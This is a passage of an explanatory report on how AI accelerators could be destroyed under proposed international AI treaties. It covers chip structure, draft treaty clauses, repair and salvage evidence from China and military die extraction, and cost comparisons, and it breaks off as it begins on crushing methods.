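# Destroying AI accelerators and confirming that the destruction is permanent

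## What an AI accelerator is made of and why an agreement might destroy it

An AI accelerator is a processor for AI computation, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU or a Google TPU, together with its memory. Companies install thousands of accelerators in data centers to train new AI models and run finished ones. The most capable models require a great many accelerators, and only a handful of factories can make these chips, so people who want governments to slow or halt AI development often propose controlling the hardware. States would declare their accelerators and let other states monitor them. Under some proposals, states would also destroy some or all of their accelerators while inspectors from a rival state or an international body watched.

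Arms control has precedents for this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 production facilities they declared. However, no agreement to destroy accelerators is in force, and Scher and colleagues leave the method to a future annex. Most of the evidence on how to destroy accelerators therefore comes from the destruction of hard drives and other data media, electronics repair and recycling, and nuclear and chemical disarmament, so applying it to accelerators requires inference.

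### From logic die to server

The computing happens on the logic die, a single piece of silicon about the size of a large postage stamp. It contains a very large number of units that work in parallel, mostly multiplying and adding. An ordinary processor's cores can do more complicated things but get through far fewer operations (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025). Nvidia's H100, which the treaty drafts use as their unit of computing capacity, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

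High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die. To generate each word or piece of a word, the accelerator reads a language model's weights (the numbers set by training) from this memory, along with a growing record of the conversation so far. The logic die usually spends more time waiting for this data than calculating with it, so memory is a large part of what makes an accelerator useful. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and can read about 3 terabytes per second.

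An HBM stack consists of eight or twelve memory dies on top of a base die. Metal-filled holes through the silicon carry power and signals up the stack. The industry standard long limited the stack's height to 0.72 millimeters, so manufacturers grind the dies very thin, and thin dies warp and break easily. More than a thousand wires connect one recent stack to the logic die. Ordinary circuit boards can't hold wires that close together, so the logic die and the HBM stacks share an interposer, a slab of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. The stacks line two edges of the logic die, and the other two edges carry data out of the package.

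The substrate, a laminated board under the interposer, spreads the fine connections out to contacts coarse enough for normal soldering. The logic die, HBM, interposer and substrate together form the package, which leaves the factory as one sealed part. The package sits on a circuit board with components that convert the server's power to the low voltage the silicon needs. Together, the package and board form a module, the unit that a technician installs or removes. A common server design holds eight H100 modules, along with conventional processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling.

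Some of these parts are much harder to replace than others. Only a few factories, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan, can make leading logic dies. HBM comes mainly from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and Patel and colleagues identify the tooling for the vertical connections as the main bottleneck when a manufacturer converts ordinary memory lines to HBM. If each bonding step succeeds 99 percent of the time, only about 92 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, and the share is lower for taller stacks. The supply chain is so narrow that one toolmaker can threaten it. In April 2025 the South Korean toolmaker Hanmi pulled its service teams out of SK Hynix's factories during a commercial dispute, and Patel and colleagues judge that Hynix was then months, perhaps weeks, from being unable to ship its most important products. Circuit boards, power supplies and server cases are far less scarce.

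People already reuse HBM because it is scarce. US export controls bar loose HBM stacks from China but allow finished chips that contain HBM if the chips stay under a performance limit. Patel and colleagues describe a network of firms that moves HBM into China inside GPU packages, from which buyers then desolder the stacks. So a finished stack can survive removal, even though stacks are delicate to manufacture. The packages in that trade were presumably undamaged, so the trade is weaker evidence about stacks from a crushed or burned accelerator.

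A whole module can go straight into another server of the same design. A bare logic die is harder to reuse, because it works only with memory and an interposer whose layout matches its own, and whoever recovered one would need something close to the maker's packaging process. Interposers and substrates fit a single design and have little value apart from it. These last judgments are inferences from how the parts fit together. If they hold, smashing a server or snapping a module's circuit board destroys the cheap parts and may leave the expensive ones working. Permanently destroying an accelerator requires destroying the logic die and every stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

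### Article V, paragraph 7

The most detailed treaty language on destruction is one paragraph in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Their agreement would ban AI training runs above a fixed amount of computation and require every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Each party would have 120 days to inventory those clusters and would then update its register at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where they exist. Moving AI chips (the draft's term for accelerators) would require 14 days' notice and approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff. Paragraph 7 of Article V governs how a chip is removed from the register.

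Its first sentence provides that broken, defective, surplus or decommissioned chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body coordinates certification of their destruction. The likely purpose is to prevent false reports. If a host, meaning the state or company that owns the chips, could remove a chip from the register just by reporting it broken, it could report a thousand failures and move a thousand working accelerators to a secret site. The rule would also apply constantly, even without any disarmament, because accelerators break often. According to Patel and colleagues, GPUs fail more than other data-center chips, and HBM is the leading cause. An accelerator retired over one bad HBM stack may still contain a sound logic die and several sound stacks, so treating it as functional is more accurate than it first appears.

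The agreement would also ban states from destroying chips without oversight, even though destroying them would serve its aims. An inspector who arrives afterward and finds only scrap cannot easily tell how many accelerators it came from or whether the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was removed first.

The third requirement is that "destruction or rendering permanently inoperable" takes place under oversight, by methods the technical body has approved, and is recorded in a destruction certificate. Under this wording, a host could either reduce the hardware to fragments or leave it whole and make sure it never runs again. The second option depends on the meaning of "permanently", which the draft does not define. Inspectors have to worry about a state with its own chip industry, which may be able to repair faults that a data-center technician could not.

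Finally, the paragraph prohibits salvage or resale of components unless the technical body expressly authorizes it. This closes a gap in Article II, which defines AI chips as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations. A lawyer could argue that a loose HBM stack doesn't meet that definition, but the salvage clause covers any stack taken from declared hardware. Article VI separately requires new HBM to be tracked from fabrication. The technical body could authorize harmless salvage, such as the recovery of power supplies. A host could also ask to keep its HBM, and the draft doesn't say when the technical body should agree.

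A bracketed note leaves the rest to an annex. The annex will have to specify which destruction methods count, how small the pieces must be, whether the whole module or only the package must be destroyed, and what an inspector must see before signing. It may also need a lower limit on cluster size. Other parts of Article V don't require monitoring for clusters below 16 H100s, but paragraph 7 covers AI chips in general. Read literally, it would bar a university laboratory with four H100s from scrapping a dead one unless someone was there to watch.

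A second version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its paragraph 7 is nearly the same, but in this version a central body, the International Superintelligence Agency, oversees and certifies the destruction of chips. The agency's structure copies that of the organization that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its 15-member council decides most matters by majority vote. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body only "coordinates" certification, the parties do much of the monitoring themselves, and the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Under that arrangement, the inspector watching the chips being destroyed would quite possibly be an official of the host's main rival, who has the strongest motive both to check carefully and to learn about the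 chips.

Two smaller differences between the texts matter for destruction. The book version measures a cluster by its arithmetic speed alone, while Scher and colleagues also count memory, so chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes between them need monitoring even if they calculate slowly. A stock of salvaged HBM therefore matters more under their rule than under the book's. The book version's notes also explain that gathering chips in declared places makes it easier to "destroy" them if a party persists in violations, while Scher and colleagues write "disable".

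Neither version requires anyone to destroy a working accelerator. Scher and colleagues considered requiring it, and they acknowledge that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others ample time to intervene. They kept the chips to preserve the use of today's AI models, but say they may not have struck the best balance.

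### Proposals that go further

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a much simpler deal, in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He thinks a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better, because it would leave the hardware available for safety research or ordinary business, but the simpler deal would be far easier to enforce. Each side would still need to know roughly how many chips the other has, since uncounted chips would not be destroyed. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to get within about 5 percent. That may be optimistic, since two published estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 differ by half.

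An essay from the spring of 2026 goes further, with the slogan "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain". It proposes removing both advanced chips and the factories that make them. It also considers the factories' suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss, which supplies the lenses for those machines. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back stray chips, perhaps well above the market price. The essay argues for acting soon because AI keeps getting cheaper to build, and governments that wait may end up choosing between mass surveillance of everyone who owns a computer and air strikes on data centers. It does not settle what would be removed and what would be kept. It says that phones and laptops would survive with little loss, but the factories it would close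 also make chips for them.

Destruction has a different role in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments find the existing chips (98.5 percent of them, by the project's estimate), move them to licensed data centers that both sides audit, and keep using them rather than destroying them at the outset. They also keep building more. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the growth in total computing power at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

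The threat of "mutually assured compute destruction" is supposed to keep both sides to the agreement. Each side puts its data centers where the other can destroy them. In Forethought's account, nearly all the American ones are in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the Chinese ones are in Canada, within America's. The chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival to keep running. If China detects a breach, it destroys the American data centers and stops sending messages, and the United States can do the same to China.

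Forethought doubts that the threat would work in time, because superintelligence might arrive within days of a breach, and doubts even more that anyone would carry it out. A government that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own, along with most of the physical economy, because the plan also puts chip factories and robots at risk. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from the same month, raises the opposite worry, that a government might carry out the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as its own economy depending less on AI chips. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before a government resorts to destruction. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured arrangement improves on the present one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change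 the ending*), Kokotajlo argued that the deal becomes more stable over time, because destroying the hardware would set both economies back to 2029 and the loss would be larger every year.

A wartime strike would have none of the safeguards in paragraph 7, such as an inspector on site or a signed certificate. Bombs would probably leave some packages intact in the rubble, though that is a guess based on the size and construction of the parts. Withholding the "continue" messages would cause no physical damage, and Forethought points out that a cheating state might already have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism. Plan A therefore requires destruction to be fast, while a treaty like MIRI's requires it to be permanent and provable.

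### Why destroy working hardware, and why not

Greenblatt gives the main reason for destroying working accelerators, which is that it is easier to check that a chip is gone than to check what it is doing. Monitoring chips in use would take a lot of work under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility for every medium-sized training run and approve the run in writing. They would confirm that the code uses only methods from an approved list, and the technical body's staff would have supervised access to the training data. Elsewhere, inspectors would need to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. Security devices on the chips might eventually take over much of this work, but Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that the devices need two to five more years of development.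 Until then, according to the notes to the treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gathering chips in monitored sites is the only feasible alternative to destroying every stockpile.

That supervision has to continue for as long as the chips exist, and agreements often don't last. The American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons held for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the limits expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. If inspectors leave a monitored data center, its owner still has the accelerators, whereas an owner whose accelerators were destroyed has to make or buy new ones. How long that takes depends on whether the factories are still running. Destroying the stock while production continues would only delay the owner. The decade that Scher and colleagues mention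 assumes that the supply chain is eliminated too.

Destruction is easy to check when an inspector has identified a single accelerator and watched it being reduced to dust. It would be harder to check under a treaty covering hundreds of thousands of units, whose owner may want to substitute dummies, keep back the HBM or hide the layout of the logic die. These problems look easier to solve than determining what a computation is for, since they concern physical objects at a known place and time, but no state has yet tried to solve them for accelerators.

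The main objection to destruction is that the hardware does useful work. Even old GPUs can serve hospitals, laboratories and businesses, whereas surplus warheads contribute nothing to an economy except uranium that power plants can burn. Destroying the hardware permanently ends that work, including for users who had no part in dangerous training runs. It may also make AI less safe. Forethought, which on balance leans toward holding hardware back, concedes that abundant computing power lets developers run large models whose reasoning people can read, while scarcity would push them toward smaller, more opaque ones.

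States could instead switch accelerators off and seal them in storage under inspection, so that they could use the chips again if AI turned out to be safer than they feared. But someone would have to guard the seals for years, and a government that abandoned the deal would have its whole stock back within days or weeks. Storage therefore lacks most of the advantage that destruction has over monitoring.

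The civilian loss would also depend on how an agreement measured cuts. If each side had to destroy a fraction of its units, it would give up its oldest and slowest ones first, losing little useful work and little capability. If each side instead had to destroy a fraction of its total computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents for instance, it could still choose which machines to give up, but it could no longer meet the quota with hardware it was about to retire anyway.

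## What can be repaired or salvaged from a damaged accelerator

An agreement to destroy accelerators has to define when one is beyond recovery. The best evidence on repair comes from China. US export rules bar Nvidia from servicing its H100 and older A100 chips there, so owners must find other repairers. In mid-2025 about a dozen small companies offered repairs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story. One Shenzhen firm, which had fixed gaming cards for 15 years, was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. A second firm could repair 200 a month.

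The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the second charged about a tenth of the chip's original price. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* puts the black-market price of an H100 then at $45,000 to $53,000, so a repair at the first firm cost roughly 3 to 6 percent as much as a replacement. Neither firm gave a success rate. Their customers' chips had mostly worn out after years of constant use, and nobody had tried to make them unrepairable. How much survives deliberate damage depends on whether the damage stops at the circuit board or reaches the package or the silicon.

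### Why "defective" does not mean "dead"

Nvidia designs the H100 with more units than it needs and switches some off, because throwing away every flawed die would be ruinously expensive. The share of good dies falls exponentially as dies get larger, according to the research organization Epoch AI, and the H100's logic die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. According to Nvidia's published description of the H100's architecture, the full die has 144 processor blocks. The server module uses 132 of them, so a twelfth are switched off, and the plug-in card version uses only 114. The die also has connections for six HBM stacks, of which the 80-gigabyte H100 uses five.

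The industry standard for HBM also provides spare data lanes between the stack and the logic die, and spare rows of memory cells that can replace faulty ones.

An accelerator that fails its self-test may have lost very little of its function. A data center will retire a chip that makes occasional errors, because one bad chip can spoil a long training run. A less demanding owner might keep using it, with software that steers work away from any bad block. Switching blocks off permanently usually involves fuses that the maker sets at the factory, so a repair shop may not be able to do it. A state with its own chip designers would have a better chance. This inference from the chip's design supports the treaty drafts' rule of counting defective chips as functional.

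Spare capacity also makes very local damage a questionable way to destroy a chip. A hole drilled through one processor block removes less than 1 percent of the blocks. It would probably still disable the chip, because it would also cut wiring that other blocks share and cracks would spread from its edge, but an inspector needs more certainty than that to certify the destruction.

### Dead board, intact package

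The fault is often outside the silicon. A damaged power connector disabled one H200, a $30,000 successor to the H100, and a technician revived it by disconnecting a single resistor (3DTested, *Busted 12VHPWR connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU*). A bent card can also be repairable. After a car crash folded a small gaming card in half, a technician got it running again by resoldering one memory chip, though the card's circuit board was unusually short and barely reached the bend (Tom's Hardware, *RTX 5060 Ti survives car crash after being bent in half*).

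If the board can't be repaired, a technician can move the package to a working one. A grid of solder balls connects the package to the board. The technician melts the solder, lifts off the package, cleans away the old solder, attaches new balls ("reballing") and solders the package to the new board. Mein-MMO's *Technician saves a graphics card* describes a card so badly damaged that only the processor was worth keeping. The processor passed a stress test on its new board.

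This work is difficult for one person at a workbench. Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes an experienced technician's transplant that nearly failed. In the site's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery*, the repairer had to reball the processor and replace a memory chip twice.

Chinese workshops perform the same operation on a production line. Videos that leaked in October 2026 show workers unpacking new RTX 5090 gaming cards, Nvidia's most powerful, and stripping off the coolers. According to Schräer's *China* (2026), an article on the German site Hartware, the workers then lift the processor and memory chips from the original board, solder them to a custom board and fit a slimmer cooler that suits a server. An earlier account, 3DTested's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China*, describes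 machines that place components to within 15 micrometers, nitrogen-filled ovens that prevent oxidation, and a 24-hour test for each finished card. Up to eight of the cards fit in one server.

The scale of this trade is uncertain. Tom's Hardware estimated that the workshops convert thousands of cards a day, but Fox and Lion caution in *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) that the figure rests on the leaked footage. The trade is at least large enough that Tangermann's Futurism story, *Leaked Video Shows Chinese Factory Taking Apart Thousands of RTX 5090s* (2026), cites it as one reason the cards have become so expensive and hard to find. None of these accounts gives a failure rate, but it is probably low, because custom versions of the card now start at $8,500 and a business that ruined many of them would not last long.

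Those cards worked before the workshops took them apart. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes salvage from dead ones. Its reporters visited Chinese repair shops that recover silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs and sometimes fit more memory than Nvidia ever sold with the same processor. One man they met did not consider desoldering and reballing a GPU especially difficult.

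An accelerator should be easier to transplant than a gaming card in one respect, because it has fewer parts to move. The RTX 5090's sixteen memory chips sit around the processor on the board, so the workshops must move seventeen parts, while an H100's memory is inside the package and moves with it. But a large package bends more when it gets hot, and a bent package may not solder evenly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes, reports that Chinese firms strip down A100s and H100s and reconfigure them into systems for running trained models, even though the aging chips are becoming less reliable.

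The usual obstacle to repair is a lack of spare parts. 3DTested's *$10,000 RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell workstation GPU reportedly snaps* describes a card that broke at its connector in transit and stayed useless because nobody could buy the replacement part. The RTX 5090 workshops solved that problem by having their own boards made, and a government could do the same for accelerators. A host might not even need new boards if it kept a stock of modules with failed packages and good boards. After an inspector had watched a module's board being smashed, the host could mount that module's package on a good board from the stock.

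### Package broken open, dies intact

Reusing a logic die or HBM stack that has been separated from its package is much harder than reusing a whole package, even if the part isn't cracked. Thousands of microscopic solder bumps connect each piece to the interposer, and a hardened resin called underfill normally fills the gaps between the bumps. To get a working part, a salvager has to soften or remove the resin, melt the bumps, lift a thin piece of silicon without flexing it, and then rebuild the bumps well enough to bond the part to a new interposer.

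The trade in HBM desoldered from packages shipped to China avoided most of this work. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, describe one route. A distributor supplied Samsung HBM to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company, which had a contractor mount it beside a cheap logic die and then shipped the packages to China. Patel and colleagues think the packagers used weak solder with a low melting point so that the stacks would come off easily. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, report that the route appeared to be closed by February 2026, since the revenues of the firms involved had returned to normal.

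If Patel and colleagues are right about the solder, those packages were designed to be taken apart, whereas an ordinary accelerator has strong joints meant to withstand years of heating and cooling. There seems to be no public figure for how many working stacks a salvager could recover from a hundred H100s.

Laboratories remove HBM from ordinary accelerators for analysis, but this is little evidence of how much of it anyone could reuse. For *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, TechInsights extracted a twelve-layer Micron stack from an Nvidia Blackwell Ultra accelerator, X-rayed it, cut through it and peeled it apart layer by layer. This kind of analysis only requires the stack's structure to survive. It doesn't matter if the heat ruins the memory cells or half the bumps tear off, and a second sample can replace a spoiled one. Reusing a stack requires more than a thousand good connections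 and memory that still holds data. Heat is a particular worry because memory cells tolerate less of it in manufacture than logic circuits do (Zakaria, 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*). A stack might therefore look undamaged after removal and still fail.

The evidence for salvaging bare dies is better, though it comes from much simpler chips. Military aircraft stay in service for decades after manufacturers stop making their electronics. Often a commercial chip contains the right die in the wrong package, usually plastic where the military needs ceramic. *Advances in Die Extraction and Re-Packaging for Obsolete Semiconductors*, a set of slides from two firms that sell repackaging (GCI/Force), describes how technicians remove the plastic chemically and mechanically, take off the old gold connections, plate the contact pads with nickel, palladium and gold, and wire the die into a ceramic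 package.

In the firms' own tests at 250 degrees Celsius, the original plastic parts lasted 25 hours, while extracted dies with new plating in a high-temperature package lasted more than 6,000. A memory chip and a programmable logic chip from the F-16 fighter passed the military's qualification tests. According to Heale's US Air Force article, *Technology Transition Candidate*, the test that proved the process for military use cost $692,000. Engineers then replaced a discontinued radio amplifier in 90 days for $10,000, when a redesign would have cost about $2 million and taken years. Oil companies, which need electronics that survive in hot wells, have used the process for more than 150,000 parts.

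These dies had a few dozen contacts, or about 160 in one case, and the technicians could reach them from above. An accelerator's logic die has tens of thousands, spread across the whole face bonded to the interposer. The donor chips were also new parts from authorized distributors. Even so, the process was slow enough that the Air Force paid one of the firms to automate it, partly to raise yields, according to Inknowvation's *Integrated Circuit (IC) Die Extraction Reassembly Automation*. For accelerators, the military work mainly shows that opening a package does not by itself make a die useless. The firm the Air Force paid also offers to grind dies thin and stack them, so some of the skills needed for memory already exist outside the big manufacturers.

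### Cracked logic die, intact memory

A crack through the logic die cuts power lines, signal wires and transistors through many layers at once. Chip designers can correct mistakes in prototypes by cutting and rejoining individual wires with a beam of ions, but each repair covers a wire or two. No known technique could reconnect everything along a crack. Switching off the blocks on either side of the crack wouldn't help much either, because the remaining blocks depend on shared wiring that crosses the whole die.

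A punch or press aimed at the center of the package could shatter the logic die but leave the HBM memory stacks intact, because they sit toward the edges. Newer accelerators have more pieces to destroy. Nvidia's Blackwell design joins two logic dies to eight HBM stacks, and an inspector would have to confirm that all ten were destroyed.

The surviving memory would be worth salvaging. HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula. Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte as a very conservative price for smuggled HBM. At that price, the five 16-gigabyte stacks in an H100 would be worth $1,200, and the eight 36-gigabyte stacks in a B300 would be worth a little over $4,300.

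People already salvage memory that is much cheaper than an accelerator's. Liang's *Memory chip shortage drives surge in China's used phone chip market* reports that in early 2026, when demand from AI had caused a severe shortage of ordinary memory chips, Chinese recyclers raised their offers even for phones that no longer worked. Memory chips removed from old phones sold for 40 to 60 percent of the price of new ones, according to *Memory Cost Drop Halves Price of Used Smartphones for Recycling* (Nan, 2026). A scrapped phone that had cost 20 yuan (about $3) the year before sold for 100 or even 200. In April the price of a common new memory chip fell by more than 40 percent, and the price of used phones dropped by about half within the month, although the recyclers' tools had not changed.

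Phone memory comes off a circuit board fairly easily, so its recovery rate can't be applied to HBM. The motive for salvage still applies, as China's shortage of HBM is far worse than its shortage of phone memory ever was. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97 percent of the world's HBM. Before the export rules took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out during 2026. China's output of AI chips will then depend on the HBM it can make or smuggle. Of the roughly 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM, and half would use a different, slower kind of memory.

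A destruction program that spared the memory would leave a major source of HBM. A million B300s contain 8 million HBM stacks. If a quarter of those survived and each new accelerator used eight, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does, they would be enough for 250,000 accelerators, slightly more than Huawei is expected to make with Chinese HBM in 2026.

The stacks often don't suit the chips they would be used with. Most of the stockpiled Samsung memory is an older generation that doesn't fit Huawei's newest design, the Ascend 950DT. But Huawei has adapted to its memory supply before. It used the Samsung stacks in the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks it may have built another chip around the memory its Chinese supplier could provide. A state with millions of salvaged stacks of one type would have good reason to design an accelerator for them.

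### Everything fractured

Once every die has broken, no working part of the accelerator remains. The fragments of a logic die are no longer connected to power or to each other. The same is true of an HBM stack that has fractured from top to bottom, because its memory dies are linked to anything outside the stack only through the vertical connections and the base die.

A less thorough blow might split a stack between layers and leave some of the thin memory dies unbroken. Restacking those dies would require equipment and skill close to a memory manufacturer's own, along with a way to test each die, since the separation may have damaged them. Anyone who could make new dies would have little reason to try. If the base die broke off and left the memory dies above it intact, reusing them would pose much the same problem. A cautious standard would still require breaking every layer, because a stack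 looks like a single chip from the outside and an inspector can't see which layers have cracked.

Once the accelerator is broken into fragments, they have value as copper, gold and other metals, and perhaps as information about the chip's layout. The maximum fragment size is a matter for destruction standards, but the aim is that no piece contains a whole working die.

### Precedents from chemical weapons and plutonium

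Neither treaty draft defines "permanently", but earlier disarmament agreements had to settle a similar question. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines destruction as converting chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for producing chemical weapons. It also requires shells and other devices to be made irreversibly unusable as such. Chemicals need the qualifier "essentially" because a chemist with enough money could remake almost any molecule from its remains.

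An accelerator with a shattered logic die and intact HBM can no longer compute, but it still contains a component that the owner may find hard to get elsewhere. Destroying mustard agent poses a similar problem. Hot water breaks the agent down into thiodiglycol, which is far less dangerous but can be used to make mustard again, and the Convention lists it as a controlled precursor. When the United States destroyed its stockpile at Aberdeen, Maryland, it sent the resulting liquid to a treatment plant where bacteria broke down the thiodiglycol too.

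Plutonium is an element, so no chemical process can turn it into something else. In 1994 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed the "spent fuel standard", under which surplus weapons plutonium should become roughly as hard to use in weapons as the plutonium in used fuel from civilian power reactors. The world already had much more civilian plutonium of this kind than surplus weapons plutonium, and the amount was growing. Making the surplus even harder to use would have gained little while the civilian plutonium stayed as it was.

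The United States and Russia later agreed to dispose of at least 34 metric tons of plutonium each, and a 2010 amendment called for both to irradiate it in reactors. Irradiation surrounds the plutonium with intensely radioactive waste and changes its mix of isotopes (forms of the same element with different weights), which makes it less suitable for weapons. But the American plant meant to make the reactor fuel ran far over budget. The Obama administration proposed mixing the plutonium with inert material and burying it deep in a salt formation in New Mexico. Vladimir Putin objected in 2016 that the United States could dig up the diluted plutonium, purify it and use it in weapons again. Russia suspended the agreement that October and withdrew from it in 2025.

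Russia's technical objection was sound. Dilution doesn't change the isotopes, so the main barriers to recovering the plutonium are the effort of separation and the guards at the site, both of which the owner controls. Burial would, however, make recovery slow and conspicuous. Russia also had political motives, and its conditions for resuming the agreement included an end to American sanctions and a reduction of NATO forces in eastern Europe.

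Taking an accelerator apart resembles dilution because it leaves the valuable pieces unchanged and relies on the difficulty of putting them back together. Cracking the silicon is closer to irradiation because it changes the pieces themselves. A rival government will judge a method by what the host's best engineers could undo, and is unlikely to accept a Shenzhen repair shop's failure as sufficient proof.

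### Comparing salvage with new production

By analogy with the spent fuel standard, a chip's destruction could be considered sufficient if rebuilding from the residue costs at least as much as making a new part. Suppose processing one destroyed part costs *c*, and a fraction *y* of attempts produces a working part. Each working part then costs *c*/*y*. Recovered and new parts both need packaging afterward, so that cost roughly cancels out. If a new part costs *n*, destruction is sufficient when *c*/*y* is at least *n*.

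Smashing only the circuit board is far from enough to make repair unprofitable. At the Shenzhen firm's highest repair price, $2,800, and the lowest black-market price of an H100, $45,000, repair would stop being worthwhile only if fewer than about one attempt in sixteen succeeded. That comparison is for whole modules, and a rebuild with a new board would cost more than an average repair, but the margin is large. The gap between repair and resale prices also grows with scarcity. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, reports that banned Blackwell systems were selling in China for up to $1.1 million, about double their original price.

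It is less clear whether intact logic dies are worth salvaging. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, and put the number of dies TSMC supplied at 2.9 million. If the dies came from those wafers, each cost around $170. Nobody who could buy dies at that price would pay technicians to extract old ones from broken packages, but a state without access to TSMC might. Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so a sound H100 die would be better than anything China can make at home. Cracking the die makes salvage not worthwhile for either kind of state, because *y* is then at or very near zero and *c*/*y* exceeds any plausible *n*.

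Whether HBM is worth salvaging depends much more on who is salvaging it. A 16-gigabyte stack costs $240 at Epoch AI's conservative price. If careful removal, cleaning and testing cost $50 per attempt (an invented figure, for illustration), a buyer in an open market would lose money when fewer than about 21 percent of the stacks worked. Rough handling might damage enough stacks to bring the share below that.

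A state short of HBM has a different *n*. Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei 950DT sells for about $20,000. If a comparable chip needs eight stacks and Huawei has every other part waiting, one stack could be worth as much as $2,500 to the state, less a share of the cost of those other parts. At the same $50 per attempt, salvage would then pay off at a yield of just over 2 percent. Yields on new stacks are also low in China. Zakaria cites experts who expected that, until at least the second half of 2026, fewer than 40 percent of the HBM3 stacks made by CXMT, China's leading memory manufacturer, would work. For such a state, HBM passes the test only if the stacks are physically broken. Heating a package or prying it apart would be too unreliable.

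The cost of salvage should be compared with the cost of getting a new part in secret, because a cheating state may not be able to use parts bought openly. The draft by Scher and colleagues would track new HBM from the factory, so each stack bought openly would appear in a register, while a salvaged stack that a certificate lists as destroyed would not. Getting a new part in secret costs more as monitoring of the factories improves, and if an agreement closed the factories altogether, a new part might not be available at all. As the Air Force's radio amplifier shows, engineers will spend $10,000 to recover one small chip if the manufacturer no longer makes it.

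The better an agreement controls new production, the more thoroughly it has to destroy existing accelerators. While factories are running and selling freely, there is little point in grinding accelerators to powder to stop a state from recovering a few stacks it could buy. A laboratory that recovers a dozen stacks at enormous expense also poses no threat, since large training runs need thousands of accelerators. Recovery becomes dangerous when it is cheap and reliable enough for a production line, as it is for gaming cards in the RTX 5090 workshops.

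Whether salvage is profitable can also change after an inspector has signed the certificate. The phone recyclers' margins shifted within weeks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. It expects Huawei's larger handicap to then be its weaker logic dies, which would make salvaged memory matter less and salvaged logic dies matter more. Better tools could also raise the yield from residue that looks worthless today, particularly if the host keeps custody of it. An annex that set a recovery cost in dollars would soon be out of date. Requiring a break through every logic die and every layer of every HBM stack would stay valid longer, because it doesn't depend on the price of memory.

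## Shredding, crushing, melting and dissolving chips

A host can break every logic die and every layer of every HBM stack by cutting, crushing, melting or dissolving the silicon. Companies that dispose of old storage drives already have machines for cutting and crushing, and some metal smelters take circuit boards. However, nobody seems to have published a trial of any of these methods on an accelerator.

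### Bending, drilling and crushing

The crudest method, bending or snapping the module, ruins the circuit board but leaves a package that a workshop could transfer to a new board. The board is a somewhat flexible laminate of glass fiber and resin, while the package is a stiff block of silicon on its own substrate, usually with a metal frame or lid. So the board curves or breaks just outside the package, and the solder joints at the package's corners may tear, but the silicon hardly bends.

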